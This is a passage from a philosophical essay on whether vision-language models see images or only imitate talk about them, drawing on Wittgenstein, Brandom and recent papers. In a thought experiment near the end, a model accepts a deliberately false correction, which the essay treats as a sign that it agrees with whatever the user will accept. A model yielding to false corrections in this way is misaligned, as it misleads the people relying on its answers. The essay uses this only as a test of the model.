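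The evidence is weaker for an encoder that researchers study only from inside. Such an encoder produces no label that could be wrong, and the name "duck" for one of its features comes from a researcher. Wittgenstein continues his diary example in a way that fits this case. The man discovers that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now use "S" to announce a rise without the instrument, but it no longer matters whether he has recognised the same sensation each time. The encoder's "duck" feature would likewise acquire a use if engineers connected it to a camera that photographs ducks. It would then matter whether the camera went off at the right moments, and the feature could be wrong about that. Until the feature has such a use, an error has no consequences outside the encoder, and the evidence mainly supports claims about what the encoder discriminates.

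A VLM can respond to an objection in many more ways. If a user objects to "duck", it can withdraw the answer, point to the bill or choose similar pictures, as people do when they explain what they see. But it is hard to tell whether the model is taking part in the language game or only imitating it.

### Taking part or imitating

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that language models don't take part in the language game, and the argument would apply equally to VLMs. It relies on Robert Brandom's account of assertion. A person who says that a picture shows a duck is committed to the claim that it shows a bird, and owes a reason if challenged. Other people keep track of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to say it. According to Fenoglio, when people talk to a model, only the people do any of this. They decide whether the output is correct and answer for the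 consequences, and the output has no standing until they take it up.

Fenoglio holds that greater capability wouldn't change this. To take part, a system would have to occupy a position in which others could challenge and sanction it and it bore the consequences of losing its entitlements. Behaviour alone could not show that a system occupies such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

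The point about accountability is strong. A radiologist who repeatedly misses tumours may lose her licence, whereas a hospital may stop using a model that does the same, but it's unclear in what sense the model has lost anything.

The claim that only people settle what is correct is less convincing. Suppose a VLM tells a birdwatcher that the bird she called a duck is a young goose, and she checks a field guide and agrees. Fenoglio would say that the correction counted only because she accepted it. But a friend's correction would also count only if she accepted it, so her acceptance doesn't distinguish the model from the friend.

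Fenoglio's criterion also can't be a requirement for seeing. Monkeys give no reasons and hold no entitlements, yet they see one grating and then the other. Fenoglio is writing about meaning and responsibility. A model might fail to *assert* that a picture shows a duck, but that wouldn't settle whether it *sees* one.

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied agents that had no human language to imitate. Two agents had to coordinate over ten steps using seven signals. Each could observe only its own state but needed to know the other's, so they had to develop a use for the signals. Their signals came to carry mainly information about their own states. When the environment echoed their signals back, the agents also learnt to detect when the echo differed from the signal they had meant to send.

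These agents resemble Wittgenstein's builders in that a bad signal can spoil a task they share. They also show that a system can develop a check on its signals without copying human conversations about mistakes. But the check is narrow, because if an agent chose the wrong signal for its state and the environment echoed that signal correctly, there would be no mismatch to detect. Only the failure of the task could reveal the error, and the researchers decided what counted as failure. The agents' signals also concerned their own states, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about pictures.

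A VLM is in almost the opposite situation, because it has vast amounts of human conversation to copy. Wittgenstein imagines children from a tribe that has never encountered trains, who learn a game of trains from other children without knowing that it copies anything. He suggests one might say that the game doesn't make the same sense to them as to us. A critic could say the same of a VLM that defends its answer "duck" by mentioning a bill. The VLM's defender can reply that children also learn to give reasons by copying, long before anyone holds them responsible for what they say. If so, the fact that a model learnt by imitation doesn't settle whether it is now giving reasons or only copying them.

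### A conversation about the duck-rabbit

Suppose the visitor to the laboratory shows a VLM a new duck-rabbit and asks what it is. The model answers that it's a duck, and the visitor asks why. "Because it has a bill" would be very weak evidence that the model sees the image as a duck, since it could predict a bill from the word "duck" alone. "Because of the long flat part on the left" would be stronger evidence, provided that the model said the bill was on the right when the visitor showed it a mirror image.

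The visitor then objects that a duck wouldn't have a notch in the back of its head. If the model only says "You're right, it's a rabbit", it may have inferred from the objection that the visitor wanted a different answer. It would be more convincing if it added that the notch could be a mouth and the bill a pair of ears, because the visitor hadn't mentioned a mouth or ears. The model would then have reinterpreted the parts together, as a person does when they see the other animal. It could still have worked this out without any change in how it processes the picture, so a researcher would want to examine its activations as well.

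The visitor's most useful move is to correct the model wrongly, for example by saying that the drawing is really a skunk and that the model should look at the tail. If the model agrees and describes the tail, it apparently treats whatever the visitor will accept as right. This is the diary problem again, with the visitor's opinion in place of the diarist's. If the model answers that no part of the drawing could be a tail, and maintains this when the visitor insists, it is judging its answer by the drawing. It should also give way when the visitor is right, since a model that rejected every correction would be no better.

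Next, the visitor lays out pictures of ducks and rabbits in unfamiliar poses, so that the figure's outline is little help, and asks which ones resemble what the model sees now. The choice counts as evidence only if it matches the model's latest description.

The next day, the visitor starts a new conversation. A model with fixed weights and no memory of the first one will repeat any mistake that it admitted the day before. If a person did this every morning, people would soon stop taking her admissions seriously. The critic can fairly say that the model retracted its claim without being bound by the retraction. The defender can answer that a person with severe amnesia also forgets her admissions, and nobody concludes that she can't see a duck. But unlike the model, she lived for a long time among other speakers before she lost her memory. The critic's case would be weaker against a VLM that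 remembered its corrections and worked with the same people for months, for example on a bird survey, where they relied on its answers and it had to deal with the results of its mistakes.
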